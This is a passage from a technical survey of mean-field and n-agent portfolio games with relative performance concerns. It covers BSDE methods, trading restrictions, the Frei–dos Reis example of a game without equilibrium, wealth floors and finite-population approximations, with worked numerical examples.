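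A standard result from filtering theory, the study of estimation from noisy observations, lets the managers replace the unknown growth rate with their current estimate, and B with the part of the price movement that the estimate didn't predict, divided by σ. From their point of view, the replacement for B is also a Brownian motion. The market then has a known but changing growth rate and a single source of noise, so managers can still reproduce the benchmark by trading.

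The best payoff is therefore still that of a manager without competitors, evaluated at wealth x − f. With a linear benchmark, f is still θx̄ whatever the managers believe. The decomposition with θ/(1−θ) also still holds exactly, and only the one-agent problem inside it changes.

That problem has an additional state variable, the accumulated evidence y. Under exponential utility, a manager without competitors no longer holds the Merton portfolio for the current estimate. A fall in the stock reduces the manager's wealth and also makes future prospects look worse, so the stock is riskier than its volatility alone implies. In the example with a year to go and δ = 1, the manager holds $1.92 million instead of $2 million. With a linear benchmark and θ = 0.5, every manager in the game holds twice as much, $3.85 million.

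With a curved benchmark, f also depends on y, because new evidence changes how likely the average fund is to reach each level. In units where σ = δ = 1, the holding under exponential utility is

π = (c + f_y)/(1 − f′),

where c is the holding without competitors and f_y is the change in the cost of the benchmark per unit of evidence. Evidence and price move together, so managers can hedge this risk with the stock as well. If the benchmark depends only on the average, the authors prove that f is smooth and unique under the same slope condition and a mild growth condition.

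*Relative wealth concerns with partial information and heterogeneous priors* (Deng, Su and Zhou, 2020) studies N investors who each start with their own estimate of the hidden growth rate, which can vary over time. The investors have exponential utility and a linear benchmark. In numerical simulations, they trade more aggressively when they care about relative wealth, and the others tend to follow the investor with the most accurate initial estimate.

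A simple case without learning shows how some managers' beliefs affect other managers' holdings through the benchmark. Suppose that half of the managers are certain that the stock grows at 12 per cent a year and the other half are certain that it grows at 4 per cent, with σ = 0.2 and δ = 1. Without competition, the optimists would hold 3 and the pessimists 1. With θ = 0.5, the average holding is 4, the optimists hold 5 and the pessimists hold 3. The pessimists triple their investment without changing their opinion of the stock, because they expect the optimists' funds to rise whenever the market does.

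### Beyond one shared stock

All of these solutions require managers to be able to buy the benchmark. Adding more shared stocks causes no difficulty, but adding own noise does. A manager whose stock also has random movements of its own can't reproduce the average exactly, and f is then no longer a market price that is the same for everyone. Lacker and Zariphopoulou's exponential model includes own noise, but only with a linear benchmark. The 2026 paper leaves the problem open for nonlinear benchmarks, even under exponential utility.

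If wealth must stay positive, only managers with x of at least f can cover the benchmark, so the set of admissible wealth levels changes over time with the population. The solution is expected to have the same form inside that set, but this hasn't been proved. When wealth is divided by the benchmark instead of having the benchmark subtracted from it, the problem remains open for utilities other than power utility, because it isn't clear what a manager would have to buy to cover the benchmark.

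## Random and uncertain markets

Most of the solutions so far need growth rates and volatilities that everybody knows in advance. A variant of the base case changes only the growth rate, which is 8 per cent for the first half of the year, then 12 per cent if B has risen by mid-year and 4 per cent if it has fallen. In the second half, a manager with exponential utility and no competitors holds $1.5 million if the rate is 12 per cent and $0.5 million if it is 4 per cent, so no constant holding is optimal. Less obviously, the manager holds less than $1 million in the first half, even though the growth rate is then certain to be 8 per cent.

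An HJB equation can handle this example if B becomes an extra state variable. But if the parameters depend on the whole history of the market, no short list of state variables is enough. Most work on such games therefore uses backward stochastic differential equations (BSDEs).

### Equations with a fixed end

The simplest BSDE is dY = Z dB with Y(T) = ξ, where the random amount ξ becomes known only at time T. Y(t) may depend only on what has happened by time t, so Y can't equal ξ at all times. The solution is the forecast Y(t) = E[ξ | path of B up to t], and Z(t) is the amount by which the forecast changes per unit move in B. The equation determines both Y and Z, because only this Z brings Y to ξ at time T. For example, if ξ = B(T)², then Y(t) = B(t)² + T − t and Z(t) = 2B(t).

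In general, dY = f dt + Z dB, where the generator f may depend on Y and Z. In the investment games f usually contains Z², and the equation can then fail to have a solution. For example, if dY = −½Z² dt + Z dB with Y(T) = ξ, then e^Y has no drift by Itô's formula, so Y(t) = log E[e^ξ | path of B up to t]. This is finite only if e^ξ has a finite mean, and the mean is infinite when ξ = cB(T)² with c ≥ 1/(2T).

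Horst, Schmidek and Zhang (2026) trace the theory of BSDEs in *Multidimensional quadratic BSDEs with weak interactions and their applications in mean-field games*. Bismut studied linear equations, Pardoux and Peng studied nonlinear ones, and Kobylanski proved that a single quadratic equation has exactly one solution when the terminal value ξ is bounded. There is still no general theory for systems of coupled quadratic equations.

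### A best response from a martingale

A martingale is a process whose expected change is always zero. The martingale optimality principle finds the best control by constructing, for each control π, a process R that

- starts from the same value for every π,
- ends at the utility that π produces,
- never rises on average, and stays level on average for one particular π.

That particular π is optimal, since any other control starts from the same value and ends no higher on average.

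Fu and colleagues apply the principle to exponential utility. For a manager with one stock and a guessed average X̄, set R = −exp(−(X − Y)/δ), where

dY = f dt + Z dW + Z⁰ dB, with Y(T) = θX̄(T).

R then starts and ends correctly. By Itô's formula, its expected change over a time dt is

(R/δ) [ f − πμ + ((νπ − Z)² + (σπ − Z⁰)²)/(2δ) ] dt.

R is negative, so it never rises on average if the bracket is never negative. The bracket is quadratic in π and smallest at

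π = (δμ + νZ + σZ⁰)/(σ² + ν²).

Choosing f so that this smallest value is zero gives the generator

f = δμ²/(2(σ² + ν²)) + μ(νZ + σZ⁰)/(σ² + ν²) − (σZ − νZ⁰)²/(2δ(σ² + ν²)).

None of these steps requires μ, σ or ν to be constant. Y works like a debt, in that the manager's prospects are worth the same as a guaranteed score of X − Y. Z and Z⁰ measure how the debt responds to the two noises. The manager holds the Merton portfolio for current conditions plus the best hedge of the debt. The last term of f accounts for the part of the debt's risk that a single stock can't hedge, and it makes the equation quadratic. With constant parameters and a constant average exposure C, Z = 0 and Z⁰ = θC, which gives the earlier best response.

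Without competition, Y is minus the value of the manager's future investment opportunities. In the example, the second half of the year is worth $45,000 in the good case and $5,000 in the bad one, so Y falls when B rises, which makes Z⁰ negative. At the start of the year Z⁰ = −0.022, and the manager holds $0.94 million. The manager holds less because profits and better prospects arrive together, as with an unknown growth rate.

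### The average inside the equation

In equilibrium, the final value of Y is θE[X(T) | B], where X is the wealth that results from the holding above. That holding depends on Z and Z⁰, so the final value of the backward equation depends on the equation's own solution. Wealth is determined forward from its initial value and Y backward from its final value, so the pair is called a forward-backward equation.

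It is possible to remove the forward part. Subtract from Y the part of the benchmark that has already built up, and let Ŷ = Y − θX̄. Then Ŷ(T) = 0, and Ŷ reacts to B with strength Ẑ = Z⁰ − θC, where C(t) = E[σπ | B] is the average fund's exposure at time t. Multiplying the holding by σ and averaging over the population gives

C = E[ σ(δμ + νZ + σẐ)/(σ² + ν²) | B ] / (1 − E[ θσ²/(σ² + ν²) | B ]).

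This is the old formula φ/(1 − ψ) with two additions, the hedges against Z and Ẑ. But the drift of Ŷ contains C and C², and C contains averages of Z and Ẑ over the population. Kobylanski's theorem doesn't cover this equation, because the unknown processes appear in it both directly and through their conditional expectations.

If all managers are of the same type and the parameters depend only on B, the averages disappear, because every manager has the same Ẑ and Z = 0. The equilibrium holding is then

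π = (δμ + σẐ)/((1 − θ)σ² + ν²),

and Ŷ solves a single quadratic equation with an explicit solution. The table shows holdings in the example, in millions of dollars.

| | No competition | Game with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate certain to stay at 8 per cent | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Start of the year | 0.94 | 1.32 |
| Four days before mid-year, B = 0 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Second half, growth rate 12 per cent | 1.50 | 2.00 |
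| Second half, growth rate 4 per cent | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Competition makes the managers' holdings larger. It also makes them less sensitive to uncertainty about the second half, because there is less to hedge. In the game, a good second half is worth only $10,000 to each manager and a bad one $1,111, because better conditions also raise the benchmark, which offsets much of the gain.

### Existence when competition is weak

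For mixed populations, researchers have proved theorems rather than found explicit solutions. In the two-stock model of Fu and colleagues, growth rates can depend on the past. Managers can hedge both kinds of noise exactly, so the mean-field equation has no quadratic term. The term reappears with finitely many managers, because no manager can hedge the noise specific to the others.

Fu and colleagues prove that the finite game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if every θ is below 1 and the competition weights, the growth rates and θ times the others' average starting wealth are all small enough. The limit on starting wealth comes from their method of proof, because known amounts don't affect holdings here and one could subtract them from Y before starting. They need much weaker assumptions for the mean-field game. If the managers' assets share no noise, they let θ be random, so a manager may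 become more competitive after a bad year, but θ must then be small.

Fu and Zhou give each manager a single stock and power utility, with random μ, σ and ν. The benchmark is the geometric average, and the holding, as a share of wealth, is

π = δ(μ + νZ + σZ⁰)/(σ² + ν²), with Y(T) = −(1 − 1/δ) θ E[log X(T) | B].

With δ = 1, Y and both Z terms vanish, which leaves the Merton share for current conditions. For other managers, Fu and Zhou prove that the game and its forward-backward equation are equivalent. Every equilibrium with suitable integrability comes from a solution of the equation, and every solution gives an equilibrium. Strategies may react to anything in the past, as long as the expected value of ∫π² dt over the remaining time stays below a fixed bound at every moment. (Mathematicians call this the BMO condition.)

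To solve the equation, Fu and Zhou subtract the solution for θ = 0 and turn what remains into a BSDE with a bounded final value. Every term that contains a population average now has θ as a factor, so if θ is small enough, the map from a guess for Z to the resulting Z is a contraction. A solution therefore exists whenever the largest competition weight in the population is below a threshold that depends on the horizon, the market and the managers' risk tolerance. The theorem does not give the threshold's value, and even a tiny group of very competitive managers can violate the condition. The condition is not necessary, at least for exponential utility, since the example above has an equilibrium for every θ up to 1.

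### How far the uniqueness results go

Fu and Zhou state that, below the threshold, the equilibrium is unique among all BMO strategies. Their contraction argument proves uniqueness only among solutions whose Z lies within a ball of limited size, and they give no separate argument for solutions with larger Z.

The result is stronger when μ, σ and ν depend only on a manager's type and on time. The equation then has an explicit solution with Z = 0 and a non-random Z⁰, and the corresponding equilibrium is the only one among bounded strategies, with no limit on θ beyond θ ≤ 1. To see why it is unique, suppose two equilibria have bounded strategies, and hence bounded Z and Z′. The quadratic terms in their equations differ by Z² − Z′² = (Z + Z′)(Z − Z′), where Z + Z′ is bounded. The difference between the solutions therefore satisfies an equation with only linear growth, whose only solution is zero.

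Therefore, besides the constant equilibrium of Lacker and Zariphopoulou, there is no equilibrium in which managers buy after every market rise, up to some limit. This result does not cover unbounded strategies. Fu and Zhou exclude those that satisfy the BMO and integrability conditions, but only when θ is below the threshold.

Their equilibrium is open-loop. When the parameters depend on the Brownian paths, a closed-loop equilibrium may not exist, but if one does, it is the same as the open-loop one.

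Fu and Zhou also warn against a shortcut from the one-investor theory, which treats the two exposures νπ and σπ as the control. In the game, this in effect lets managers choose the exposures separately, although a single stock fixes their ratio. In the base case with δ = 2 and θ = 0.5, the shortcut gives a holding of 1.67 instead of the correct 1.6.

### An expansion in the competition weight

If everyone has the same small θ, Fu and Zhou show how to approximate the equilibrium without solving the coupled equation. They write the holding as a power series,

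π = π₀ + θπ₁ + θ²π₂ + …,

where π₀ is the holding without competition. Each further term comes from a linear BSDE that contains only the earlier terms. The equation for π₁ uses the average wealth of managers who ignore each other, so θπ₁ is the reaction to a population that doesn't compete. The later terms correct for the fact that the others react too.

For constant parameters, the expansion can be checked against the exact equilibrium share. In the base case with δ = 2, the exact share is 2/(1 + θ/2), and the expansion is 2 − θ + θ²/2 − …. At θ = 0.1, the exact share is 1.905, and two terms give 1.9. At θ = 0.5, the exact share is 1.6, two terms give 1.5 and three give 1.625. The theorem guarantees that the error after the term in θⁿ shrinks faster than θⁿ as θ goes to zero, but it doesn't bound the error for a given θ.

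### Quadratic equations with averages of controls

Two papers from 2026 go further with quadratic equations that contain averages of controls, not of wealth. Managers in these papers are not scored against a benchmark, but their average holding affects the assets' growth rates through price impact.

Zhang (2026), in *Mean-Field Quadratic BSDEs and Related Mean-Field Portfolio Games of Controls*, studies managers with exponential utility who face only their own noise and must pay a random amount at the end. If an average holding of m raises every growth rate by λm, the best response is

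π = δ(μ + λm)/ν² + Z/ν.

Setting m equal to the average of π gives

m = ( E[δμ/ν²] + E[Z/ν] ) / (1 − E[δλ/ν²]).

Zhang sets λ = 1. For example, suppose that μ = 0.08, ν = 0.2 and δ = 1, that there is no final payment, and that each million dollars of average holding adds one percentage point to the growth rate. Managers then hold $2.67 million, instead of the $2 million they would hold if average holdings didn't affect growth. If each million added four points, the denominator would be zero and no equilibrium would exist.

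Since m depends on E[Z] and the generator contains both m² and mZ, the BSDE contains the terms E[Z]² and E[Z]Z. Zhang solves it without requiring the interaction to be weak. Zhang instead assumes conditions on the Malliavin derivative of the final payment, which measures how much a small shock to the noise at a given moment would change the payment. If enough powers of this derivative have finite means, a solution exists over a short horizon. If its exponential also has a finite mean, the solution extends to any horizon. The payment itself may be unbounded.

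Horst and colleagues treat the version with N managers, who also face common noise. Each manager has an equation whose generator is quadratic in the unknowns of all the others. Some restriction is needed, because Frei and dos Reis found systems of this kind without a solution. An earlier smallness condition limits the sum of squares over all the equations, so if the N managers are alike, each one's share of the limit shrinks like 1/N. Horst and colleagues limit the largest component instead, so their condition does not depend on N and they can let N grow.

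They also prove that the finite equilibria approach the mean-field one, with an error of order (log N)^(−α) for some α > 0. This bound is weak because it shrinks slowly as N grows. With α = 1, going from 100 managers to 10,000 only halves it. The same equations describe a market in which prices adjust until supply equals demand, and the convergence result holds there too.

### Volatility known only within a range

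So far managers have known the probabilities of all outcomes. In *Robust Nash Equilibria in Competitive Investment and Consumption Games with Relative Performance*, they know only that each parameter lies in some interval, and they prepare for the worst values. All managers who trade the same stock must agree on which values are worst. In equilibrium, the managers' strategies form a Nash equilibrium for the chosen parameters, and no other allowed parameters for a manager's own stock would leave that manager worse off. A manager who considers deviating takes the parameters as fixed.

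With one shared stock and exponential utility, the worst case is the lowest growth rate and the highest volatility, whatever the competition weights. The score's volatility is σ(π − θπ̄), where π̄ is the average holding, and π − θπ̄ is positive in equilibrium, so a higher σ always makes the score riskier. Suppose μ = 0.08 is known, σ lies between 0.2 and 0.25, and δ = 1. Managers then plan for σ = 0.25 and hold $1.28 million without competition and $2.56 million if everyone has θ = 0.5, the same doubling as before.

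With two stocks, strong competition can make the lowest volatility the worst case. In one example, half of the managers trade each stock. Both stocks have μ = 0.08, a stock-specific volatility of 0.2, and a common volatility somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. Managers of the second stock are bold and don't compete (δ = 4, θ = 0), so their worst case is a common volatility of 0.3, and they hold $2.46 million each. Managers of the first stock are cautious and competitive (δ = 0.5, θ = 0.8), and they hold $2.32 million each.

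When B rises by 1, the second group's gains lower each cautious manager's score by $295,000. The manager's own stock, after subtracting its effect on the benchmark, adds $417,000 if its common volatility is 0.3 but only $139,000 if it is 0.1. The net exposure is $122,000 in the first case and −$156,000 in the second. Low volatility is worse because the stock is then a poor hedge against the benchmark.

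The equilibrium is also explicit in the mean-field limit, but managers in the model must fix their holdings in advance as a function of time.

### Preferences that evolve with the market

A BSDE starts from preferences at a fixed final date and works backward, but many funds have no such date. Forward utilities start from the manager's preferences today, and the utility function U(t, x) then changes randomly as the market moves. They are defined by the martingale optimality principle, which requires that U, evaluated at the manager's relative wealth, never rise on average under any strategy and stay constant on average under an optimal one.

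Broux-Quemerais, Matoussi and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal investment and consumption under forward utilities with relative performance concerns*, study managers who specialise in one stock each and compare wealth and consumption with geometric averages. With power utility, U is the usual function multiplied by a random factor. The factor reacts to W and B with volatilities ζ and ζ⁰, which are part of the description of the manager, and the martingale condition then determines its drift. The best holding is

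π = [ δ(μ + νζ + σζ⁰) − θ(δ − 1)σC ]/(σ² + ν²).

Earlier work on forward utilities with relative performance had set ζ = ζ⁰ = 0, which leaves the holding of the ordinary power model.

In the base case, a manager with δ = 0.5 and no competitors holds a share of 0.5 if the utility factor doesn't react to the market. If ζ⁰ = −0.2, so that performance matters more to the manager after the market falls, the share is 0.25. A manager with δ = 0.25 and a factor that doesn't react would hold the same share, so we can't tell the two managers apart from their portfolios alone. Broux-Quemerais and colleagues use this to choose the volatility of the utility factor so that the model reproduces a portfolio they specify in advance.

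Consumption also becomes random. In the mean-field equilibrium, the spending rate solves an equation whose coefficients depend on the distribution of spending across the population, given the common noise. An explicit solution exists if the factor for consumption responds to the spending rate with the same weight for everyone. For finitely many managers, Broux-Quemerais and colleagues identify a candidate equilibrium but can verify it only in a restricted case.

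Under the martingale condition, the drift of a manager's utility factor depends on the growth and exposure of the average fund. If competitors changed their portfolios, the manager would need different future preferences to remain consistent.

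## Trading restrictions and games without an equilibrium

Fund mandates restrict what managers can trade. A European equity fund cannot buy Japanese shares, for example, and many funds cannot sell short. If all managers face the same restrictions, the game changes little. If the restrictions differ, a manager's benchmark can move with assets that the manager cannot trade. In a random market, this can leave the game without an equilibrium.

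### Restrictions that do no harm

In *Optimal Investment Under Relative Performance Concerns*, Espinosa and Touzi study managers who trade the same several stocks. Each manager i may choose only from a set Aᵢ of permitted portfolios. The sets are linear, so scaling a permitted portfolio or adding two of them gives another permitted one. A manager can be limited to stock 1, or to equal amounts of stocks 1 and 2, but a ban on short sales does not give a linear set. The managers have exponential utility, and everyone knows the growth rates and volatilities in advance.

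Let pᵢ be manager i's exposure, a list of how much the fund gains when each Brownian motion rises by 1, and let κ list the expected profit per unit of each exposure. Suppose that the other managers fix their holdings in advance, with average exposure p̄. Manager i's score then has the variance rate |pᵢ − θᵢp̄|², and the manager would like the exposure δᵢκ + θᵢp̄. Under a restriction, the best choice is the nearest permitted exposure:

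pᵢ = Pᵢ(δᵢκ + θᵢp̄),

where Pᵢ maps an exposure to the permitted one closest to it. An equilibrium solves these equations for all managers at once. For managers with a common competition weight θ, Espinosa and Touzi prove that a solution exists if θ < 1. It also exists at θ = 1 if the managers have no permitted portfolio in common except the empty one.

An equilibrium can exist with trading restrictions even when none exists without them. For example, a large population with δ = 1 faces two independent stocks, each with μ = 0.08 and σ = 0.2. If everyone may trade both, each manager holds 2/(1 − θ) million dollars of each stock, and no equilibrium exists at θ = 1. If half of the managers may trade only stock 1 and the other half only stock 2, the average holding of each stock is half of what its traders hold. Each manager then holds 2/(1 − θ/2) million dollars of their stock, which is 2.67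 million at θ = 0.5 and 4 million at θ = 1.

Managers who each specialise in one asset, as in the exponential game with own noise, are restricted in the same sense. Milder restrictions have smaller effects. If each of 11 managers may trade all but one of 11 independent stocks, and θ = 0.5, each holds 1.82 times the Merton amount of every permitted stock, compared with 2 times without restrictions.

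The uniqueness result in the 2015 journal version holds for general utility functions if managers trade freely. For restricted managers, as Fu and Zhou note, it concerns a "deterministic" Nash equilibrium, in which holdings are fixed in advance. According to *Equilibrium pricing under relative performance concerns* (2015), Espinosa and Touzi's managers also have no claims of their own to hedge, meaning uncertain amounts that a manager must pay or will receive at the end, such as a guarantee sold to clients.

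*A financial market with interacting investors* (Frei and dos Reis, 2011) adds bounded claims and lets growth rates and volatilities be random. If all managers face the same linear restriction and at least one has θ < 1, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Because the managers share the restriction, each can hold θ times the others' average portfolio to cancel the benchmark, as with one shared stock.

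Unequal restrictions prevent this copying. A manager in the two-stock example who may trade only stock 1 cannot hedge the benchmark's exposure to stock 2. At θ = 0.5, this risk is as bad for the manager as a guaranteed loss of about $8,900 a year. The equivalent loss is finite because constant holdings produce normally distributed gains, but holdings that react to random events can produce gains with much fatter tails.

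### Two equations without a solution

Frei and dos Reis first show the problem in a pair of backward equations (BSDEs), stripped of any market:

dY₁ = Z₁ dW, with Y₁(T) = ξ,

dY₂ = −(Z₁² + ½Z₂²) dt + Z₂ dW, with Y₂(T) = 0.

Here ξ is a bounded random amount. Y₁ is the forecast of ξ, so it stays within the same bounds. The accumulated variance of Y₁ is ∫Z₁² dt.

To solve for Y₂, let N(t) = exp(Y₂(t) + ∫Z₁² ds), with the integral running from 0 to t. By Itô's formula, dN = N Z₂ dW. A positive process without drift cannot rise on average, so

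E[ exp(∫Z₁² dt) ] ≤ exp(Y₂(0)),

where the integral now covers the whole period. If the left-hand side is infinite, no finite Y₂(0) will do, and the second equation has no solution.

It remains to find a bounded forecast whose accumulated variance has an infinite exponential moment. Let dM = dW/√(T − t), starting from zero. By time t, M has accumulated the variance s = log(T/(T − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches T. Measured on the clock s, M is an ordinary Brownian motion with infinitely long to run. Now let the forecast be 1.11 × M until M first reaches 1 or −1, and constant from then on. (The exact factor is π/(2√2), where π is the number 3.14159….)

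The forecast ends at ξ, which is 1.11 or −1.11 with equal probability. M usually reaches 1 or −1 early, but occasionally it stays between them until just before T. While it does, the forecast accumulates a variance of 1.23 for every unit of s. For large s, each further unit multiplies exp(∫Z₁² dt) by e^1.23, or about 3.4, and divides the probability that M is still between −1 and 1 by the same factor. Each unit therefore adds about the same amount to the expected value of exp(∫Z₁² dt), which is infinite because there are infinitely many units.

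With a single equation, this could not happen, because a bounded final value guarantees a solution. In the pair of equations, the bound on Y₁ does not limit Z₁ tightly enough to guarantee a solution to the equation that contains the square of Z₁.

### A manager ruined by someone else's hedge

The market version has two managers and two stocks. The stocks have independent shocks, zero expected growth and a volatility of 1, and the game lasts one year. One manager, the hedger, may hold only equal amounts of the two stocks. The other, the bystander, may not trade at all. Both have θ = 0.5. The bystander's risk tolerance is δ = 1 and the hedger's is 5.43.

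The hedger also has a claim. With M built from the first stock's shocks as before, let U = M − s/2. If U reaches 1 before it reaches −1, the hedger must pay $10.87 million (exactly π² + 1 million). Otherwise the hedger receives the same amount. The probability of having to pay is only 0.27, but a hedger who did nothing would still consider the bet as bad as a certain loss of $4.0 million.

The hedger's best strategy is to hold 5.43/√(1 − t) million dollars of each stock until the bet is settled. This leaves the hedger as well off as without the bet. But the position in each stock grows from $5.4 million at the start to $54 million if the bet is still open when 1 per cent of the year remains. The hedger's final wealth is 5.43(M + M′), where M′ is the counterpart of M for the second stock and both stop at settlement. At settlement, M equals s/2 plus or minus 1, so a late settlement brings the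 hedger a large gain from the first stock.

The bystander's score is minus half of this wealth. Each extra unit of s multiplies the bystander's disutility by e^1.36 through M alone and divides the probability of such a late settlement by the same factor. As in the pair of equations, the expected disutility is infinite, and the second stock makes it diverge faster, so the bystander's expected utility is minus infinity.

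Frei and dos Reis conclude that the game has no Nash equilibrium, since the hedger's best strategy is unique and the bystander has no choice. This conclusion holds only if an equilibrium must give everyone finite expected utility. Taken literally, the definition requires only that nobody can gain by deviating, and the outcome meets that condition because the bystander can't deviate. They also describe the outcome as ruin or bankruptcy, although the bystander's own wealth never changes and only the comparison with the hedger becomes unbearable.

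The failure has a different cause from the one at ψ = 1, where every manager wants to hold more than the average. Here the hedger would follow the same strategy even with θ = 0. Letting both managers trade more stocks does not help either if those stocks are unrelated to the shocks behind the bet.

Unequal restrictions alone do not prevent an equilibrium. When there are no claims and the parameters are known in advance, Frei and dos Reis give a short proof that an equilibrium exists for any closed convex restrictions, including bans on short sales, unless every θ is 1. When the parameters are random, a term for the market's growth enters the managers' equations in the same place as a claim. An equilibrium still exists if these terms and the claims are close enough to constants and everyone is allowed to hold nothing. The counterexample relies on a claim, not on random growth rates.

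### Stopping slightly early

The hedger can spare the bystander by giving up only a little expected utility. A list of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε in expected utility by deviating alone. Frei and dos Reis prove that one exists for every ε > 0 when the restrictions are linear and nested, meaning each manager may hold everything the next, more restricted manager may hold. As before, at least one θ must be below 1.

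The construction starts with the least restricted manager, who solves the investment problem as if alone but stops trading once wealth reaches a limit K or −K. If K is large, the loss from stopping is less than ε. The second manager then faces a bounded benchmark, solves an ordinary problem and also stops trading at a limit. The first manager can hedge the second's trades because both are allowed to make them. The procedure continues down to the most restricted manager, who needs no limit because everyone else can hedge that manager's trades.

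Frei and dos Reis call the freer manager's sacrifice solidarity, though they also mention legal limits and a wish to keep a weak competitor from dropping out. The numbers in the example are easy to work out because the hedger stops trading at a fixed date. The table shows the losses as certainty equivalents in millions of dollars.

| When the hedger stops | Loss to the hedger | Loss to the bystander |
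|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 4.0 | 0 |
| Half of the year left | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 10 per cent left | 0.27 | 9.9 |
| 1 per cent left | 0.012 | 18.4 |
| Hedges until settlement | 0 | infinite |

If the hedger gives up $12,000, the bystander's loss becomes finite but is still $18.4 million. That loss grows without limit as ε shrinks, so an ε-equilibrium with a tiny ε meets the formal requirement but leaves the bystander almost as badly off as before. To protect the bystander in any ordinary sense, the hedger would have to give up much more.

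For restrictions that are not nested, Frei and dos Reis propose a weaker notion called sequentially delayed equilibrium. In each round, every manager chooses a nearly best response to the others' choices in the previous round, and the permitted error shrinks each round. Such a sequence exists for any closed restrictions, but it need not converge.

### A floor on final wealth

Restrictions can also apply to the result instead of the portfolio. In the mean-field game of Campi and colleagues, all managers start with wealth a and must finish with at least c, where 0 < c < a. Each maximises

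E[ X(T) − (γ/2)(X(T) − θX̄(T))² ],

with γ > 0 and θ between 0 and 1, but not equal to 1. The managers are risk-neutral about their own wealth, and γ sets the penalty for being away from θ times the average.

A floor at the end is awkward for a method that chooses holdings moment by moment, because each choice affects whether the manager can still reach the floor. If the manager instead chooses the final wealth ξ directly, the floor becomes a simple limit on the choice, and the starting wealth becomes a budget. In a market with one stock and one source of noise, any suitable ξ is attainable at the price E[Yξ], where

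Y = exp(−ρW(T) − ½ρ²T) and ρ = μ/σ.

A dollar costs more in scenarios where the stock does badly, because Y is high there. (If the only noise is common, B replaces W.) Given a guess m for the average, the best final wealth is

ξ = max( c, θm + (1 − hY)/γ ),

with h chosen so that E[Yξ] = a.

The consistency condition requires m to equal the average of ξ, given the common noise. The Lasry-Lions condition fails here, so Campi and colleagues use a contraction argument. For a given h, raising m by 1 raises ξ by at most θ, with or without the floor. They prove that exactly one equilibrium exists, but only for markets with just own noise or just common noise. With both noises and a single stock, a manager could not produce every ξ.

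Their numerical examples use a one-year game with μ = 0.1, σ = 0.2, a = 5 and c = 4.5. Their formulas give these results for γ = 0.5 and θ = 0.75.

| | Own noise only | Common noise only |
|---|---|---|
| Initial share in the stock, no floor | 45% | 150% |
| Initial share in the stock, with floor | 33% | 59% |
| Probability of finishing below 4.5, no floor | 5% | 14% |
| Probability of finishing at exactly 4.5, with floor | 7% | 32% |

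Managers take larger positions under common noise because the benchmark moves with them. The floor therefore costs them more, and in a bad year they all end on it. Under own noise, managers end on the floor individually, and the floor lowers average final wealth only from 5.20 to 5.16.

The simulated portfolios also become more cautious as the end approaches and wealth nears the floor. Stronger competition or a smaller γ increases the holding of the stock. In three of the four simulated combinations of γ and θ, however, managers sell the stock short even though its expected return is 10 per cent. Campi and colleagues attribute the short positions at γ = 2 to a wish to protect wealth, but a manager who wanted only that would hold no stock and finish with wealth of 5 for certain.

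The quadratic penalty is a better explanation. With γ = 2 and θ = 0.25, the most desirable final wealth is θm + 1/γ, or about 1.6 without the floor. The managers start with 5, far above this level, and can lose money by shorting a rising stock. The floor raises their average final wealth from 4.24 to 4.71. Without a floor, managers switch from short to long positions where aγ(1 − θ) = 1. They hold no stock there, which explains why the floor hardly ever matters for a band of parameters in the simulations.

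*Relative portfolio optimization via a value at risk based constraint* (2025) uses a softer constraint than a fixed floor: each manager must keep up with the other managers' wealth with at least a chosen probability. Depending on the parameters, the game has one equilibrium or several. If the required probabilities add up to at most 1, no two managers meet their constraints in the same scenario.

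Neither kind of constraint would necessarily have protected the bystander. A floor limits losses, but the harm in that example came from the hedger's gains, so the hedger's wealth needed an upper limit. The quadratic criterion would have avoided the infinite loss, because it requires only that the hedger's wealth have finite variance.

### Does a large population help?

If more bystanders join the game, each judged against the average of all the others, the hedger's weight in that average falls. With two bystanders the expected loss is still infinite, but with three or more it is finite and the game has an equilibrium. Frei and dos Reis note that, for any fixed bounded forecast, the exponential moment of the accumulated variance becomes finite when the variance is multiplied by a small enough constant.

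They also show the converse, that for every constant, however small, some bounded forecast has an infinite moment. So no number of bystanders prevents the failure for all claims. In the example, the failure returns if the bet and the hedger's risk tolerance grow in proportion to the number of bystanders. When there is only one hedger, limiting the size of the claims by the same bound for every population size would rule this out.

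When many hedgers have the same bet, their gains don't cancel in the average. Suppose half of an infinite population are hedgers with θ = 0, all with the bet and the restriction described above, and the other half are bystanders with θ = 1. The two stocks' shocks are now common noise. Every hedger follows the same strategy as before, and the average is half of a hedger's wealth. The bystanders' score is again minus half of a hedger's wealth, and their expected utility is again minus infinity, so the failure persists in the mean-field limit. It would disappear if each hedger's bet and stocks depended only on that hedger's own noise, since the gains would then average out, or if the bystanders cared less about the comparison, with θ below about 0.45.

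Existing theorems cover cases related to this example, but none determines when an equilibrium exists in a large population with random markets, unequal restrictions and strong competition. For linear restrictions and parameters known in advance, Espinosa and Touzi prove that the equilibrium portfolios converge as the population grows, if the average of the maps Pᵢ converges to a limit U and θU shrinks every exposure. Fu and Zhou allow random parameters and agent-specific noise, but only with weak competition and no trading restrictions. Campi and colleagues impose the same floor on everyone.

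Stopping early also works differently as a remedy in a large population. If all hedgers stop when 1 per cent of the year is left, the result is still an ε-equilibrium, and each gives up $12,000. But no single hedger can move the average, so one who stops alone gives up the $12,000 without helping any bystander.

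## Finite populations and the error of the mean-field approximation

The mean-field solution can approximate an n-agent game in two senses. Convergence means that the Nash equilibria of the n-agent games approach a mean-field equilibrium as n grows. The ε-Nash property means that if all n agents use the mean-field strategy, they form an ε-equilibrium, with ε going to zero as n grows.

A mean-field equilibrium can have the ε-Nash property even if no finite equilibria converge to it. One example is the euro game with the target 4 tanh(m), c = T = 1 and a starting average of zero. If all N funds use the strategy that keeps the average at zero in the mean-field limit, their own noise moves the final average by about s/√(2N). A fund that foresaw this movement perfectly would save only about 2s²/N, so the strategy is almost optimal in a large population. But Cecchin and Dianetti proved that the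 exact equilibria of the finite games approach only the two outer paths.

### An agent inside its own average

In *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, Lacker and Zariphopoulou solve the exponential game for n managers as well as for infinitely many. The average X̄ includes the manager's own wealth, so the score is

X − θX̄ = (1 − θ/n) X − (θ/n) × (sum of the others' wealth).

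With two managers and θ = 0.5, a dollar of profit for one manager raises the average by 50 cents and the benchmark by 25 cents, so that manager's score rises by 75 cents.

Suppose that the others keep constant holdings, and let C be the average exposure to the common noise B, including the manager's own. The part of the score's variance rate that the manager can influence is

(1 − θ/n)² ν²π² + (σπ − θC)².

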